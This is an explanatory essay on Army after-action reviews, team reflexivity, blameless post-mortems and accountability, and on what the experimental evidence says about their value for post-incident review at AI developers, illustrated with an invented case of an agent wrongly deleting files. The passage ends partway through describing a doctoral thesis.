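# After-action reviews and team reflexivity as a model for post-incident review at AI developers

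## What after-action reviews, team reflexivity and blame-free norms are

An after-action review is a structured discussion in which the people who took part in an event work out what they intended, what happened, why, and what to change. The US Army developed the practice in the 1970s to train combat units, and hospitals, flight crews, fire departments and software companies now use versions of it. Team reflexivity, a related concept from organisational psychology, is the extent to which a team openly reflects on its objectives, strategies and processes and adapts them.

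Companies that build AI systems have reason to study after-action reviews and team reflexivity. Their systems fail, both when customers use them and inside the company, and the companies must decide whether the people involved should routinely review these failures. The case for routine reviews depends on whether teams that reflect perform better afterwards. It also depends on whether reviews help only when people feel safe from blame, because a company that expects lawsuits may find it hard to promise that safety.

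### The Army's procedure

Morrison and Meliza (1999), in *Foundations of the After Action Review Process*, trace the review partly to the group interviews of S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian in the Second World War. Marshall could not reconstruct battles from official records, so as soon as the fighting ended he gathered the men who had fought and led them in reconstructing the battle together. He and his colleagues held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone.

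The Army wanted to escape the "performance critique". Umpires at mock battles guessed the outcome from cues such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle ended, the senior umpire lectured the soldiers on the result and their mistakes. Soldiers resented and doubted the lecture because it rested largely on opinion. By the early 1970s, the Army's trainers broadly agreed that the critique did more harm than good.

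Better measurement made an alternative possible. In 1973 the Army Research Institute, the Army's behavioural science laboratory, fielded a system in which each soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To "shoot" an opponent, he read the number through the scope, fired a blank and reported the number to a controller. During early trials, soldiers began meeting without being told to, to work out who had hit whom. The Institute's researchers turned that habit into a formal procedure in the mid-1970s. The National Training Center, where units began fighting mock battles against a dedicated opposing force in 1982, then made the after-action review its primary method of feedback, which raised the review's standing across the Army.

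The Institute's early studies found that these training programmes worked, but the researchers never tested the review separately from the telescopes and mock battles used with it. The Army adopted the programmes as a whole.

The U.S. Army's 1993 manual on after-action reviews, Training Circular 25-20, defined the review as a professional discussion in which soldiers "discover for themselves what happened, why it happened" and how to improve. The Army's later guidance, in the *Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews* (2013) and *FM 7-0, Training* (2021), divides the agenda into four parts.

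The facilitator, who may come from inside or outside the unit, opens the review by restating the plan, meaning the mission, the commander's intent and the standard for each task, or by having junior leaders restate it. In a formal review, the commander of the opposing force also explains the other side's plan. Morrison and Meliza give a fictional case in which a tank company loses a platoon on open ground because another platoon never gave it covering fire. At this stage of the review, the company establishes that the plan did call for covering fire, but only implicitly.

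The group then reconstructs what happened, often in chronological order. The facilitator collects as many views as possible, from the rifleman's to the enemy's, without telling anyone what was good or bad, and asks open questions because these are less likely to put soldiers on the defensive. In the tank example, the company learns that the covering platoon reached its position late.

Next the participants decide what went right and wrong. They judge this against the Army's written standard for the task, so a unit can win the mock battle and still find that it did something badly. If they need to refer to someone, they use the duty position ("the platoon leader") instead of the officer's name. This agenda has no separate step for asking why things happened, but civilian versions often add one. *After Action Review*, from the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP), makes "Why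 did it happen?" one of its four questions. That form suits accidents better, since a list of what went right and wrong can leave out the causes.

At the end of the review, the unit proposes its own solutions and names who is responsible for each. The tank company might choose a new way to coordinate one platoon's movement with the other's fire. The facilitator then leaves so that the soldiers can talk in private, and leaders follow up with retraining or new procedures.

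The Army allows 30 to 45 minutes for a platoon's after-action review and about two hours for a battalion's. The reviews need little equipment, and the Army's 2013 guide describes a squad going over a skirmish using pinecones to represent its members.

Army trainers constantly repeat that an after-action review is not a critique or an evaluation. They reason that a critique gives one person's viewpoint and discourages everyone else from talking, and that soldiers remember more of what they work out themselves. But when Salter and Klein observed forty platoon and company reviews at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana for *After Action Reviews* (2007), they found that many of even the best trainers talked too much and slid into lecturing. They also cite an older study in which Army researchers counted 1,959 comments and only 354 questions across six videotaped reviews. Anyone who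 measures the effect of reviews therefore has to check whether the teams held discussions or lectures.

The rule against grading is also weaker outside the discussion, because commanders use the results to assess the unit. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (2025), which announces the newer circular on reviews, TC 7-0.1, describes the review as "a primary tool in training evaluation". A soldier who admits a mistake therefore relies on the restraint of people who will later judge the unit.

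The practice has spread under many names. In *Debriefs*, Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues (2018) list after-event reviews, huddles, hot-washes and post-mortems, and cite a meta-analysis that found well-run debriefs improved team effectiveness by about 25%. Debriefs range from a set questionnaire that hospital staff fill in after a patient falls to the informal conversations some fire crews have after every call.

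### Team reflexivity

Michael West, a British organisational psychologist, developed the idea of reflexivity in the 1990s to describe one way in which teams differ. In 2000 he defined it as the extent to which team members "overtly reflect upon, and communicate about" their aims, strategies and ways of working, and adapt them to present or expected circumstances. *Team Reflexivity as an Antidote to Team Information Processing Failures* (2015), by Schippers, Edmondson and West, repeats this definition.

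West's original concept had three steps: reflection, planning, and action or adaptation. Schippers and colleagues illustrate reflection with a breast cancer team. Its members might ask whether seeing every referred patient within 14 days is the right target, or whether the surgeon dominates decisions while the nurse's information goes unheard. Planning would turn the answer into an intention, such as having the nurse speak first, and action would be doing so at the next meeting. Schippers and colleagues concede that adaptation does not always follow reflection, and a team that talks well but changes nothing does not meet the definition. Most recent researchers still treat the three steps as a single quality.

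An after-action review is a scheduled meeting, so a manager can require one, and an experimenter can assign one to half the teams in a study and withhold it from the rest. Reflexivity is a habit that teams have to varying degrees, and researchers usually measure it by asking team members about it. A manager cannot simply order a team to have this habit, though regular reviews might build it. Teams can also reflect without a meeting. Konradt, Otte and colleagues (2015), in *Reflexivity in teams*, argue that teams do so during their work as well as between tasks.

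The two also differ in what they question. Army reviewers take the commander's intent and the task standard as given and ask how well the unit met them. A reflexive team may also question the goal itself, as the cancer team does when it asks whether waiting time is the right thing to measure. An AI developer that reviewed an incident the Army's way could find that its engineers followed the launch checklist poorly, but never ask whether the product should have launched.

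### The blameless post-mortem

Software engineers hold a review called a post-mortem after an outage or other failure. John Allspaw, an engineering executive at the online marketplace Etsy, made the "blameless" version well known with a 2012 post on the company's engineering blog. Etsy's *Blameless problem solving* describes how employees meet after an incident whose outcome surprised them, build a timeline together, draw lessons and recommend changes. According to *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made*, an article in the business publication Quartz, each engineer gives a detailed account, without fear of punishment, of what they did, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and what they think happened.

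Allspaw argued that blame deprives a company of the knowledge it needs to prevent the next failure. He described a cycle, which *Article by John Allspaw on Blameless Postmortems in Etsy with key takeaway* reproduces, that starts when an engineer contributes to a failure and managers punish, shame or retrain that engineer. Trust between engineers and managers drops, and engineers stop describing what they did. Managers then know less about how the work gets done, and further errors become more likely. This mechanism is plausible, but Allspaw based it on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

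*Postmortems with teeth but no bite* (2019), a blog essay, describes the blameless post-mortem as central to the culture of Google's engineers, who give it a chapter in their book *Site Reliability Engineering*. The essay's working assumption is that everyone acted properly given the information and tools they had at the time. Reviewers therefore ask why a decision looked sensible when it was made, for example to an operator working at 1:30 a.m.

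The post-mortem has a narrower trigger than the Army's review. In a comparison by the consultants Darling and Parry, reprinted by Salter and Klein, companies typically call a review after failure or high stress and produce a report with recommendations, whereas the Army plans its reviews before the event and produces an action plan that the participants carry out. A team that meets only after disasters gets little practice at reviewing and learns nothing from days that went well or nearly went wrong.

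### Three kinds of protection

Writers on post-mortems often use "blameless", "just culture" and "psychological safety" as if they meant the same thing. A blame-free norm is a rule or expectation that people will not be punished for what they disclose in a review. Under the police chiefs' unusually explicit version, mistakes that an officer admits in a review "cannot be held against employees later on", reviews stay out of personnel evaluations, and nobody relays the discussion to bosses. The Army makes no such promise in its field manual, under which commanders pass written lessons up the chain. Both approaches have drawbacks. For example, lessons that never leave the room cannot help another unit.

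A just culture is a policy that protects honest error but keeps sanctions for reckless or deliberate violations. Etsy also used the term, and the blog post *Keeping a journal to fight creeping determinism* quotes its definition, which includes the phrase "making effort to balance safety and accountability". Unlike a pure blame-free norm, a just culture requires someone to decide whether an act can be sanctioned, and a person about to confess may not know how that decision will go.

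Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up, asking a question or admitting error, whereas the other two are rules or policies. Amy Edmondson, who has co-written with Schippers and West, brought the concept into research on work teams. A company can publish a blame-free rule that its staff do not believe, and a small team with a trusted manager can feel safe without one. So a study that finds benefits from psychological safety does not show that writing a policy will produce them.

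### An invented example

In this invented case, an AI developer sells an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computer. A customer asks it to clear temporary files from a project folder, and it deletes 3,400 files, including years of records on a shared drive. Two days later the company holds a review with the engineer who wrote the deletion tool, a tester, a product manager and the support worker who took the customer's call. An engineer from another team facilitates.

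The facilitator first asks what the team meant to happen. The engineer says that the agent should have deleted only temporary files inside the project folder and asked for confirmation before any large deletion. The product manager remembers that the team had dropped the confirmation step for batch jobs because customers complained about it. The two had been working from different plans for six weeks.

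To establish what happened, the group builds a timeline from the logs. The agent listed the folder, followed a link inside it to the shared drive, and treated everything there as part of the project. The support worker restored most of the files from a backup within two hours, but 200 had no copy. The agent cannot attend the review and answer questions as an opposing commander does, so the team treats the reasoning it wrote during the task as a record and checks it against the logs.

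It happened because the tool checked each file's location before following links, and the tester had no test case with a linked folder. After a pause, the engineer adds that the agent had done something similar on an internal machine a month earlier. It was the evening before a release, the loss was trivial, and the engineer told nobody.

When deciding what to change, the team agrees that the tool will check locations after following links and will again require confirmation for any deletion of more than 100 files. The engineer will fix the tool by Friday, and the tester will add the missing test case. The product manager will set up a place to report near misses, including small ones that happen the night before a release.

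The team could have found the faulty check from the logs, but only the engineer could have told them about the earlier incident. Whether the engineer would do so depends on the protection offered. Under a blame-free norm, the company could not use the admission against the engineer. Under a just culture, a manager would have to decide whether keeping quiet before a release was an honest misjudgement or a reckless one. If the engineer had seen a colleague lose a promotion after the last review, neither policy might have been enough to persuade the engineer to speak up.

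## Theory: how reflection could raise performance and how blame could interfere

In the invented review, the engineer was the only person in the room who knew that the agent had deleted the wrong files once before. The main theory of why reflection should help starts with unshared information like this. Schippers and colleagues treat a team as a system for processing information. Its members gather facts, share them, work out what they imply and reach a decision, and the team can lose or distort information at each step. They argue that teams more often magnify their members' mistakes than correct them, because a group applies its rules of thumb, including the bad ones, more consistently than a single person does, and because people think less hard when they share the thinking with others.

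### The team as an information processor

The theory starts from experiments, going back to the 1980s, which have shown that groups spend most of a discussion on what everyone already knows. A fact that only one member knows often goes unmentioned, and when it does come up, the group tends to give it little weight. A member who stays silent may assume that the others know the fact, not see why it matters, or not want to interrupt.

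Schippers and colleagues expect reflection to help because a team that stops to ask what information it has, and what it lacks, is more likely to find the missing piece. They list five conditions that earlier researchers found to help: more time, access to records during the discussion, an instruction not to form a view beforehand, treating the matter as a problem with a solution, and roles that tell everyone who knows what. A post-incident review can provide all five, but they mostly help people who have overlooked a fact or its importance, and do much less about someone who is deliberately keeping quiet. To address deliberate silence, Schippers and colleagues rely on trust and norms of open disagreement, which they think matter most when a team has been doing badly.

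Teams can also have all the facts and still process them with bias. They judge how common a problem is by how easily they can recall an example, or choose differently depending on whether someone describes the options as gains or losses. They also overrate themselves. In one experiment, people who worked alone grew disillusioned with their performance, while groups stayed optimistic about theirs even after the task was over.

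The proposed correction is for members to back each observation with concrete data, phrase it so that someone could disprove it, and question others' views as much as they argue for their own. For example, a team can test the claim "The tool checked the location before it followed the link" but not "We need to be more careful." The evidence here is thinner, since the work showing that deliberation weakens people's illusions of control was on individuals, and Schippers and colleagues knew of no equivalent research on teams.

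Finally, teams fail to update their conclusions when circumstances change. The crew of Air Florida Flight 90, which crashed in 1982, was used to flying in warm climates. When they reached "anti-ice" on the checklist, they answered "off" as usual, although it was icy. In a management game, teams of business students put more money into a failing brand if they had already spent heavily on it. Reflection should help by interrupting the work, which gives people a chance to notice that the situation has changed. Schippers and colleagues add that people drop a failing plan more readily when they must answer for how they decide than when they must answer for the result, so their remedy includes a form of accountability.

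They do not expect reflection to help every team. It takes time and energy, and it can keep people from acting when their work is simple and familiar. For example, staff might debate their relationship with customers while customers wait for a routine answer. Teams that already perform well have less to gain. Teams whose members are alike and have worked together for years may reflect only superficially, for comfort.

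Schippers and colleagues also accept a reviewer's point that reflection could make a team more biased. A team has to know which errors to look for, and a team that shares a mistaken explanation of an incident could come out of the review more confident in it. When they wrote, no one had established that highly reflexive teams are less prone to the three failures, so their model is a set of predictions.

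### How people learn from a review

Ellis and Davidi (2005), in *After-Event Reviews*, explain the benefit of reviews by how individuals learn. People do most familiar work on autopilot, following scripts based on a mental model, their working picture of what causes what. A review makes them examine that model consciously, and Ellis and Davidi think it does so in three ways.

Participants explain their own actions, which helps them form if–then rules, such as "if the folder contains a link, check where it leads before deleting anything". In *Systematic reflection*, Ellis, Carette and colleagues (2014) recommend blunt questions ("Why did you do A?") over general ones ("How effective were you?"), because these draw specific answers about participants' own conduct. They suspect that blunt questions matter more after a failure, since people readily take credit for success and blame failure on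 circumstances.

Participants also check their version of events against other people's. On their own, people overlook evidence against what they already believe, and they judge past decisions by how things turned out. Ellis and Davidi cite a study in which managers rated a decision as better when its outcome had been good. In a review, someone who disagrees with a colleague's account must at least consider it before rejecting it. How far they accept it depends on who has expertise and authority, so others may accept a senior engineer's mistaken account.

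Lastly, participants get feedback on the parts of the task as well as on the overall result. A team whose launch went smoothly may learn that one step worked only by luck. Ellis and Davidi distinguish this from ordinary feedback, in which an authority delivers a finished judgement. They call the review "a kind of guided self-explanation", which fits the Army's reasons for giving up the critique.

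Ellis and Davidi argue that an unexpected failure makes people ask why without prompting, whereas success confirms what they already believed. A formal review might therefore add most after a success, when nobody would otherwise have asked why, and companies that hold reviews only after incidents would miss this benefit. Ellis and colleagues also point out that researchers had not separated the effects of explanation, checking and feedback, so if reviews do help, nobody yet knows which part a company could safely cut.

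### Repairing the fault or questioning the goal

A team can process its information well and still answer only a narrow question. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called this single-loop learning. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, compares it to a thermostat that turns the heat on and off to keep a room at 68 degrees. A thermostat capable of double-loop learning could also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting.

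In the invented case, making the tool check locations after following links is single-loop learning, because the team fixes the fault without changing its goals. In a double-loop review, the team would ask why the company dropped the confirmation step when customers complained, and how much risk of lost files the company will accept for convenience.

Argyris and Schön apply the same idea to the people doing the inquiry. In *Organizational learning II*, they describe a chief executive who discovers that a new idea needs 275 sign-offs. The executive could cut the number, but could also ask employees how long they had known about the sign-offs and what had stopped them from objecting. Argyris and Schön call the excess sign-offs a first-order error and the silence that let them persist a second-order error. The engineer's unreported incident is also a second-order error, and repairing the deletion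 tool would not correct it.

Argyris and Schön accept that double-loop learning is not always better, since an organisation can change its values for the worse, and single-loop learning is enough when the existing goals are sound. They count a new insight as organisational learning only if it changes what the organisation does. Many teams do not achieve even single-loop learning. Schippers cites work by Edmondson and Anita Tucker, who found that people often improvise a workaround and never look for the cause.

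This distinction matters for blame because double-loop questions are the most likely to embarrass someone. Argyris argues that organisations usually correct an error if they can do so without questioning their objectives or anyone's competence and loyalty. Errors become much harder to find once "someone or some department is going to get in trouble".

Argyris's example is a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another and hoped that tighter financial reporting would reduce the rivalry. A year after the newspaper installed the new system, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were hidden inside the system. This is one consultant's account of one company, with nothing to compare it to. If he is right, though, a company could hold many reviews and complete many repairs while its most serious problems went unmentioned.

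### Three routes from blame to performance

Blame could stop a review from happening at all. Argyris describes subordinates who protect themselves by withholding information from their superiors or doctoring it, and a team can't review an incident that nobody reports. In this case, safety from blame is an antecedent of reflection, meaning that it makes reflection more likely. Widmer, Schippers and West's review of the research lists trust and psychological safety among the predictors of how much a team reflects.

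Blame could also spoil a review that does take place. People leave out embarrassing details or steer the group towards a harmless cause, and the team then fixes the wrong thing. In this case safety is a moderator, because the same discussion helps a team more when its members feel safe. Ellis and colleagues suggest that people may lack this safety after a failure, when a company is most likely to call a review.

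Blame could also harm performance directly. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report a proposal that answering for results can raise stress so much that thinking becomes rigid. An engineer who fears dismissal might work worse even on days with nothing to review.

A regression, a formula fitted to data from many teams, can separate the last two routes:

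later performance = a + b1 × reflection + b2 × safety from blame + b3 × (reflection × safety)

Suppose that reflection is 1 for teams that hold reviews and 0 for the rest, and that safety is 1 for teams whose members are safe from blame and 0 for the rest. Then a is the average score of teams with neither, b1 is the gain from reviews among teams exposed to blame, and b2 is the gain from safety among teams that hold no reviews. The extra gain from reviews when people are safe is b3, so reviews raise the average score by b1 in teams exposed to blame and by b1 + b3 in safe teams.

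The invented scores below show each route on its own.

| Route | Exposed to blame, no review | Exposed to blame, review | Safe, no review | Safe, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame prevents reviews (b1 = 5, b2 = 0, b3 = 0) | 50 | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Blame spoils reviews (b1 = 0, b2 = 0, b3 = 10) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Blame harms performance directly (b1 = 5, b2 = 4, b3 = 0) | 50 | 55 | 54 | 59 |

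In the middle row, reflection works only where people are safe from blame, which requires b3 to be positive and b1 to be about zero. The milder claim that reflection works better where people are safe requires only a positive b3.

A correlation between safety and reflection cannot establish either claim. If, in the top row, 80 of 100 safe teams hold reviews but only 20 of 100 exposed teams do, safety and reflection are closely correlated. The safe teams also perform better on average, at 54 against 51, because more of them hold reviews. Yet a review adds five points for any team, so b3 is zero. Reflection could also raise safety. Ellis and colleagues note that reflection makes team members see a task more alike, and that discovering this agreement can raise psychological safety. A good manager might also produce both safety and reflection.

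Estimating b3 requires some teams that reflect and some that don't at each level of safety, ideally with an experimenter assigning both reflection and safety at random. With equal numbers of teams in the four groups, estimating b3 as precisely as the average effect of reviews takes about four times as many teams. Researchers have used the same design to study other conditions. For example, Schippers, West and Dawson (2015), in *Team reflexivity and innovation*, proposed that reflection makes teams more innovative when their work is demanding.

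If blame only stops reviews from happening, a company could get much of their benefit by making them compulsory and detecting incidents from logs, so that nobody has to volunteer. If it spoils the reviews that do happen, compulsory ones would waste everyone's time until staff felt safe.

### The case for accountability

According to rival theories, having to answer for one's actions can improve thinking. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define accountability by who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Blame is one harsh version of it. In some experiments they cite, accountable people took contrary evidence more seriously and judged probabilities better, but in others they grew defensive and stuck with failing plans. If accountability makes people examine their own conduct more closely, b3 could be negative,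 in which case a promise of safety would weaken the review.

The effect of accountability depends largely on when people learn that they must justify themselves, and to whom. Patil and colleagues explain that people who do not know what their evaluator wants look for the most defensible reasoning, and so think more even-handedly, while people who do know can simply supply it. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with professional staff from advertising agencies, in which accountability could lead participants to stress what their key constituencies would find acceptable over what was most accurate. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only carefully crafted forms of accountability make people more self-critical, and that one condition is that they feel no pressure to justify what they have already done. People in a post-incident review have already acted, and they can often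 guess what their managers hope to hear. There is therefore a stronger case that accountability improves the next decision than that it produces an honest account of the last one.

Psychologists also distinguish accountability for how someone made a decision (process) from accountability for its outcome. Patil and colleagues report that process accountability has usually worked better in laboratory experiments, partly because it reassures people that they will be safe if they follow a defensible procedure. A just culture offers engineers much the same protection. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to workplaces. Participants in the experiments rarely knew which procedures their evaluators favoured, whereas employees usually do and can conform to them. The experimenters may also have treated the process groups with more respect than the outcome groups.

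*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports a longer test, which randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters of world events to different forms of accountability for ten months. Accountable forecasters did better than the others, and those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for method, by a margin that grew over time. Accountability for method was better at getting people to share knowledge that others could use, which is the main purpose of a review. However, the stakes were lower than in a post-incident review, because the forecasters were volunteers who risked a poor score, while an engineer may risk losing a job.

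Removing blame could also leave nobody responsible for fixing the problem. Schippers and colleagues count diffused responsibility among the reasons groups think badly, and Ellis and colleagues argue that people take more responsibility when they trace a failure to their own actions. A team that concludes "the process failed" may go back to work without putting anyone in charge of changing it. Tetlock and Mellers warn that process accountability can turn into ritual, and a review with no consequences for anyone could do the same.

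Still, a company can excuse someone for a past error and hold them responsible for a future task. In *Mutual Accountability and Its Influence on Team Performance*, Rashid (2015) distinguishes outside pressure on a team from members' habit of checking one another's progress on shared work. A team can keep the habit without the pressure. The Army already has its units name who will carry out each fix. In the invented case, the engineer could admit to the earlier incident without penalty and still have to repair the tool by Friday.

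## Controlled experiments: teams told to reflect against teams that were not

People usually get better at a task by repeating it, whether or not they discuss it. A company that introduces reviews and then sees fewer mistakes can't tell whether the reviews helped or its staff just had more practice. Experimenters separate the two by randomly assigning some teams to review their work and others to do the same task without a review, so that talent and motivation even out between the groups. The difference in their later performance estimates the average gain from reviews, at whatever level of safety from blame the laboratory provided.

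Several of the best-known experiments fall short of this design, usually because every group held some kind of review.

### Failures, successes or both

Ellis and Davidi compared two kinds of review at a training base of an elite unit of the Israel Defense Forces, where soldiers went over every navigation exercise with a commander. One was the unit's customary review, which covered failures, and the other covered successes as well. Ellis and Davidi had also wanted one group that held no reviews and another that reviewed only successes, but the army allowed neither.

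The 98 soldiers, men aged 18 to 20, were taking a navigation course. In each exercise a soldier memorized a route, then walked it alone for several hours, trying to reach about five points as fast as possible without a map. He then had about 15 minutes with a commander. In one company, the commanders asked about problems along the route and had the soldier name three things to improve. In the other, they also asked which decisions had led to success, and the soldier could name things worth keeping. The two companies went through this part of the course a week apart, so neither could learn what the other was doing. The reviews took equally long in both, which rules out extra time as an explanation.

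Commanders scored each exercise almost entirely on points reached and speed. Over three exercises of rising difficulty, the company that reviewed only failures improved from an average of 54 to 71, a gain of 17. The company that reviewed both failures and successes improved from 46 to 76, a gain of 30.

This evidence is weaker than the gap makes it look. The company that gained more had started 8 points behind, so it had more room to catch up, and it finished only 5 points ahead, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Chance alone would produce a difference in progress at least this large slightly more than one time in twenty. That calculation treats the soldiers as independent, although everyone in a company had the same three commanders. If one trio taught better, the scores would look much the same. Davidi also sat in on every review knowing what the researchers hoped to find.

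The interviews are more persuasive. Ellis and Davidi asked ten randomly chosen soldiers from each company to explain one success and one failure, and counted the causes each soldier gave. At first, both companies gave about seven causes for a failure and four for a success. A week later, the soldiers who had reviewed their successes gave about seven causes for a success, while the others still gave four. When the other company adopted the new review, its count also rose to about seven. This supports the idea that people do not examine success unless someone prompts them. However, Ellis and Davidi interviewed only 20 soldiers, so they could not test whether richer explanations led to better navigation.

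In a 2006 experiment by Ellis, Mendel and Nir, some participants who had just failed or succeeded at a task reviewed their correct actions, their errors or both, while others did no review. After a failure, every kind of review improved later performance, and reviewing both correct actions and errors helped most. After a success, reviewing only the errors worked best.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that failure lowers people's confidence as well as their sense of safety, so they also need to hear what they did right. Although this is only a conjecture, it gives a practical reason for a post-incident review to cover what worked. In the invented case, a review that discussed only the faulty tool would leave out the quick recovery of most of the files.

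Confidence also mattered in *The Effect of Filmed Versus Personal After-Event Reviews on Task Performance* (Ellis, Ganzach and colleagues, 2010), an experiment in which 112 people did a simulated business decision task twice. In between, some reviewed their own performance and others watched a film of someone else reviewing theirs. The film worked as well as a personal review. People who began with more confidence in their own ability gained more from reviewing themselves, but there was no such pattern among those who watched the film. Because the film was as effective, an AI developer could choose to share recorded reviews with teams that had no part in the incident, though an engineer who knows that colleagues will watch the recording may say less.

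### Reviews against no reviews

Gurtner, Tschan and colleagues (2006), in *Getting groups to develop good strategies*, tested Michael West's concept of reflexivity on 49 teams, each with a commander and two specialists. The teams met twice, a week apart, and worked on a simulated military air-surveillance task for seven 15-minute shifts, communicating only by email. At the start of the second meeting, the researchers asked some teams to reflect as a group and the members of others to reflect individually, and left the rest as a control group.

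Teams that reflected performed better. The researchers attributed the gain partly to how teams communicated and carried out strategies, and partly to members understanding the task more similarly. This fits the theory that reflection improves how a team processes information.

However, teams whose members reflected alone did better than teams that reflected together, which the researchers had not expected. Further analysis suggests that group reflection made commanders less active and led teams to discuss strategies too general to be useful. It seems a group can spend its review agreeing that it should communicate better without deciding who will tell whom about what.

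This is a problem for the view that reviews are valuable because discussion brings out facts that only one person knows. It may matter less for meetings held in person, because groups that can only exchange emails have a hard time reflecting together. A company could also combine the two methods by asking each participant to write a private account before the meeting, though this experiment did not test that.

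In *The Comparative Effect of Subjective and Objective After-Action Reviews on Team Performance*, Villado and Arthur (2013) tested whether teams need a recording for a review. They assigned 188 people, in 47 teams of four, to review their performance with a playback, review it from memory, or hold no review. All the teams practised the same complex task. The teams that held reviews performed better, had more confidence in their team, communicated more openly and were more cohesive than those that did not. They did no better on declarative knowledge, meaning the facts about the task that members could state.

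A survey that finds open communication in teams that reflect can't show which came first. Here the experimenters introduced the reviews, so the reviews must have produced at least some of the openness. A review after a real accident may not have the same effect, because someone may have a reason to keep quiet, such as fear of blame.

Villado and Arthur found no significant difference between reviewing with a recording and reviewing from memory. But with about 16 teams in each condition, a simple comparison of two conditions could reliably detect only a very large difference, around one standard deviation.

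Jarrett's doctoral thesis, *The Comparative Effectiveness of After-Action Reviews* (2012), which Arthur supervised, used a larger sample of 123 four-person teams (492 people). It compared six conditions, crossing the type of review with whether team members were in one place or separate places, and measured the teams over three sessions. Jarrett later published the results with Glaze, Schurig and colleagues (2016) as *The comparative effectiveness of distributed and colocated team after-action reviews*. Again, teams that held reviews scored higher on performance and on confidence in the team. Recordings added little or nothing, which supports Villado and Arthur's similar finding.

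That is good news for teams without recording equipment, but it is a poor reason to hold a post-incident review without logs. Members of a laboratory team have just done the task themselves and remember it, but in the invented case nobody had watched the agent work, so the team needed the logs.

Most of these experiments lasted hours or days, but *A Quasi-Experimental Study of After-Event Reviews and Leadership Development* (DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues, 2012) followed 173 business master's students for nine months, through four experiences meant to develop them as leaders. Those who held structured reviews developed more as leaders. The benefit was larger for students who were conscientious, open to experience and emotionally stable, and for those who already had a rich base of similar experiences.

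This is the best sign among these experiments that reviews can help over months. But DeRue and colleagues did not use a fully randomised design, so the groups may have differed from the start. They also studied the growth of individual leaders, which may not improve their teams.

### Where reviews made little or no difference

Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues (2022), in *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, ran one of the more carefully controlled experiments and found no benefit from the reviews. Students at a Chilean university played a computer game in which they had to escape a burning office building, earning points for getting out quickly, staying healthy, raising the alarm and putting out small fires. Each student played alone, and the researchers randomly assigned them to hold reviews in pairs or to hold none.

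After a practice session, pairs in the review group spent ten minutes with a facilitator answering six questions that followed much the same agenda as the Army's review. The other students spent the time reading literary passages and answering questions about them. The comparison was unusually fair because both groups had the same practice, saw their scores and were kept equally busy between sessions.

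About 12 weeks later, 84 of the original 96 students came back and played four more sessions, now set in a hotel. Their average scores were as follows.

| Group | First session, before any review | Fifth session, after three reviews | Sixth session, about 12 weeks later | Ninth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 939 | 1,407 | 1,301 | 1,527 |
| No reviews | 760 | 1,293 | 1,271 | 1,440 |

The review group was ahead throughout, but it was already 179 points ahead before its first review, and its lead had shrunk to 114 by the fifth session. After adjusting for the first session, the researchers found no significant effect of reviews on how fast students improved. The review group lost somewhat more over the break and recovered somewhat faster, but neither difference was significant. The researchers calculated that their sample gave them an 86% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect,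 so they could have missed a small benefit.

The students who held reviews nevertheless believed they had learned more. After each session they agreed more strongly with statements such as "I have a clear objective for the next session", by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations overall. A company that judges its reviews by asking staff whether they were useful could therefore get enthusiastic answers even if the reviews improved nothing. Students who rated their learning highly did improve faster during the first phase, but they also lost more over the break.

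Muñoz and colleagues found only one earlier experiment that cleanly isolated the long-term effect of a review. Morgan and colleagues (2009) trained anaesthetists to manage critical cases on a realistic simulator. Six to nine months later, those who had held a review scored 3.5% higher than before, while the control group's scores had not changed. The gain was modest, but it came from a single practice session. Wayne and colleagues (2005) compared medical residents who practised on a simulator and held reviews with residents who had not yet practised on it, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the reviews.

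*Examining the Effectiveness of the After Action Review*, a master's thesis (Cradick, 2014), also found that reviews did not improve performance overall in ordinary university courses. Undergraduates on psychology courses held reviews with their regular discussion groups over a semester, some online and some face to face. Cradick measured their grades for the course and for group activities, and their satisfaction, motivation and confidence. Cradick concluded that researchers need to find out how best to run reviews with students, not that reviews are useless to them. A course grade also depends on much besides the discussion group, so a modest improvement in the group's work might not have shown up in it.

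In a 2010 review of small-group research, Moreland and McMinn pointed out that several studies had found no significant relation between reflexivity and team performance, and that evidence of an effect was fairly limited (cited in Gabelica, Van den Bossche and colleagues, 2014, *Dynamics of Team Reflexivity after Feedback*). They concluded that reflexivity might help in certain circumstances. Most of the larger experiments described here came later, and the results of Villado and Arthur and of Jarrett have strengthened the case for reviews. But Muñoz and colleagues' null result also came later, so Moreland and McMinn's qualification still looks right.

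Gabelica and colleagues studied how much teams reflect when nobody tells them to. They had 32 pairs of students fly a simulated aircraft as pilot and co-pilot, gave each student half of the knowledge the pair needed, and provided feedback after each of four flights. The pairs seldom completed a full cycle of reflection, which meant evaluating the flight, looking for alternatives and deciding what to change. Over time they reflected more while flying, but no more when they received feedback.

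This suggests one reason experiments give different results. A control group may reflect as it works, and the more it does, the less a formal review can add. The finding also supports the Army's practice of setting an agenda, since these students rarely went on from evaluating a flight to deciding what to change.

The kind of task may also matter. The students in the fire game played without teammates, so their reviews had no shared plan to correct, whereas Gurtner and colleagues gave each team a job that its three members had to do together. That would fit the theory of the team as an information processor, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Ellis and colleagues also report gains among people working alone. None of these experiments gave the same reviews to people doing both kinds of task.

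### What to discuss, and who should lead

Some group discussions are too general to help, so what a team talks about may matter. *After Action Reviews in Teams* (Mete, 2020), a doctoral thesis, compared four kinds of review. Its 56 teams of three worked twice on a complex problem-solving task that required creativity. In between, some teams reviewed how well they had worked together, some how they had handled the task, and some both. The rest held a generic review with no set focus.

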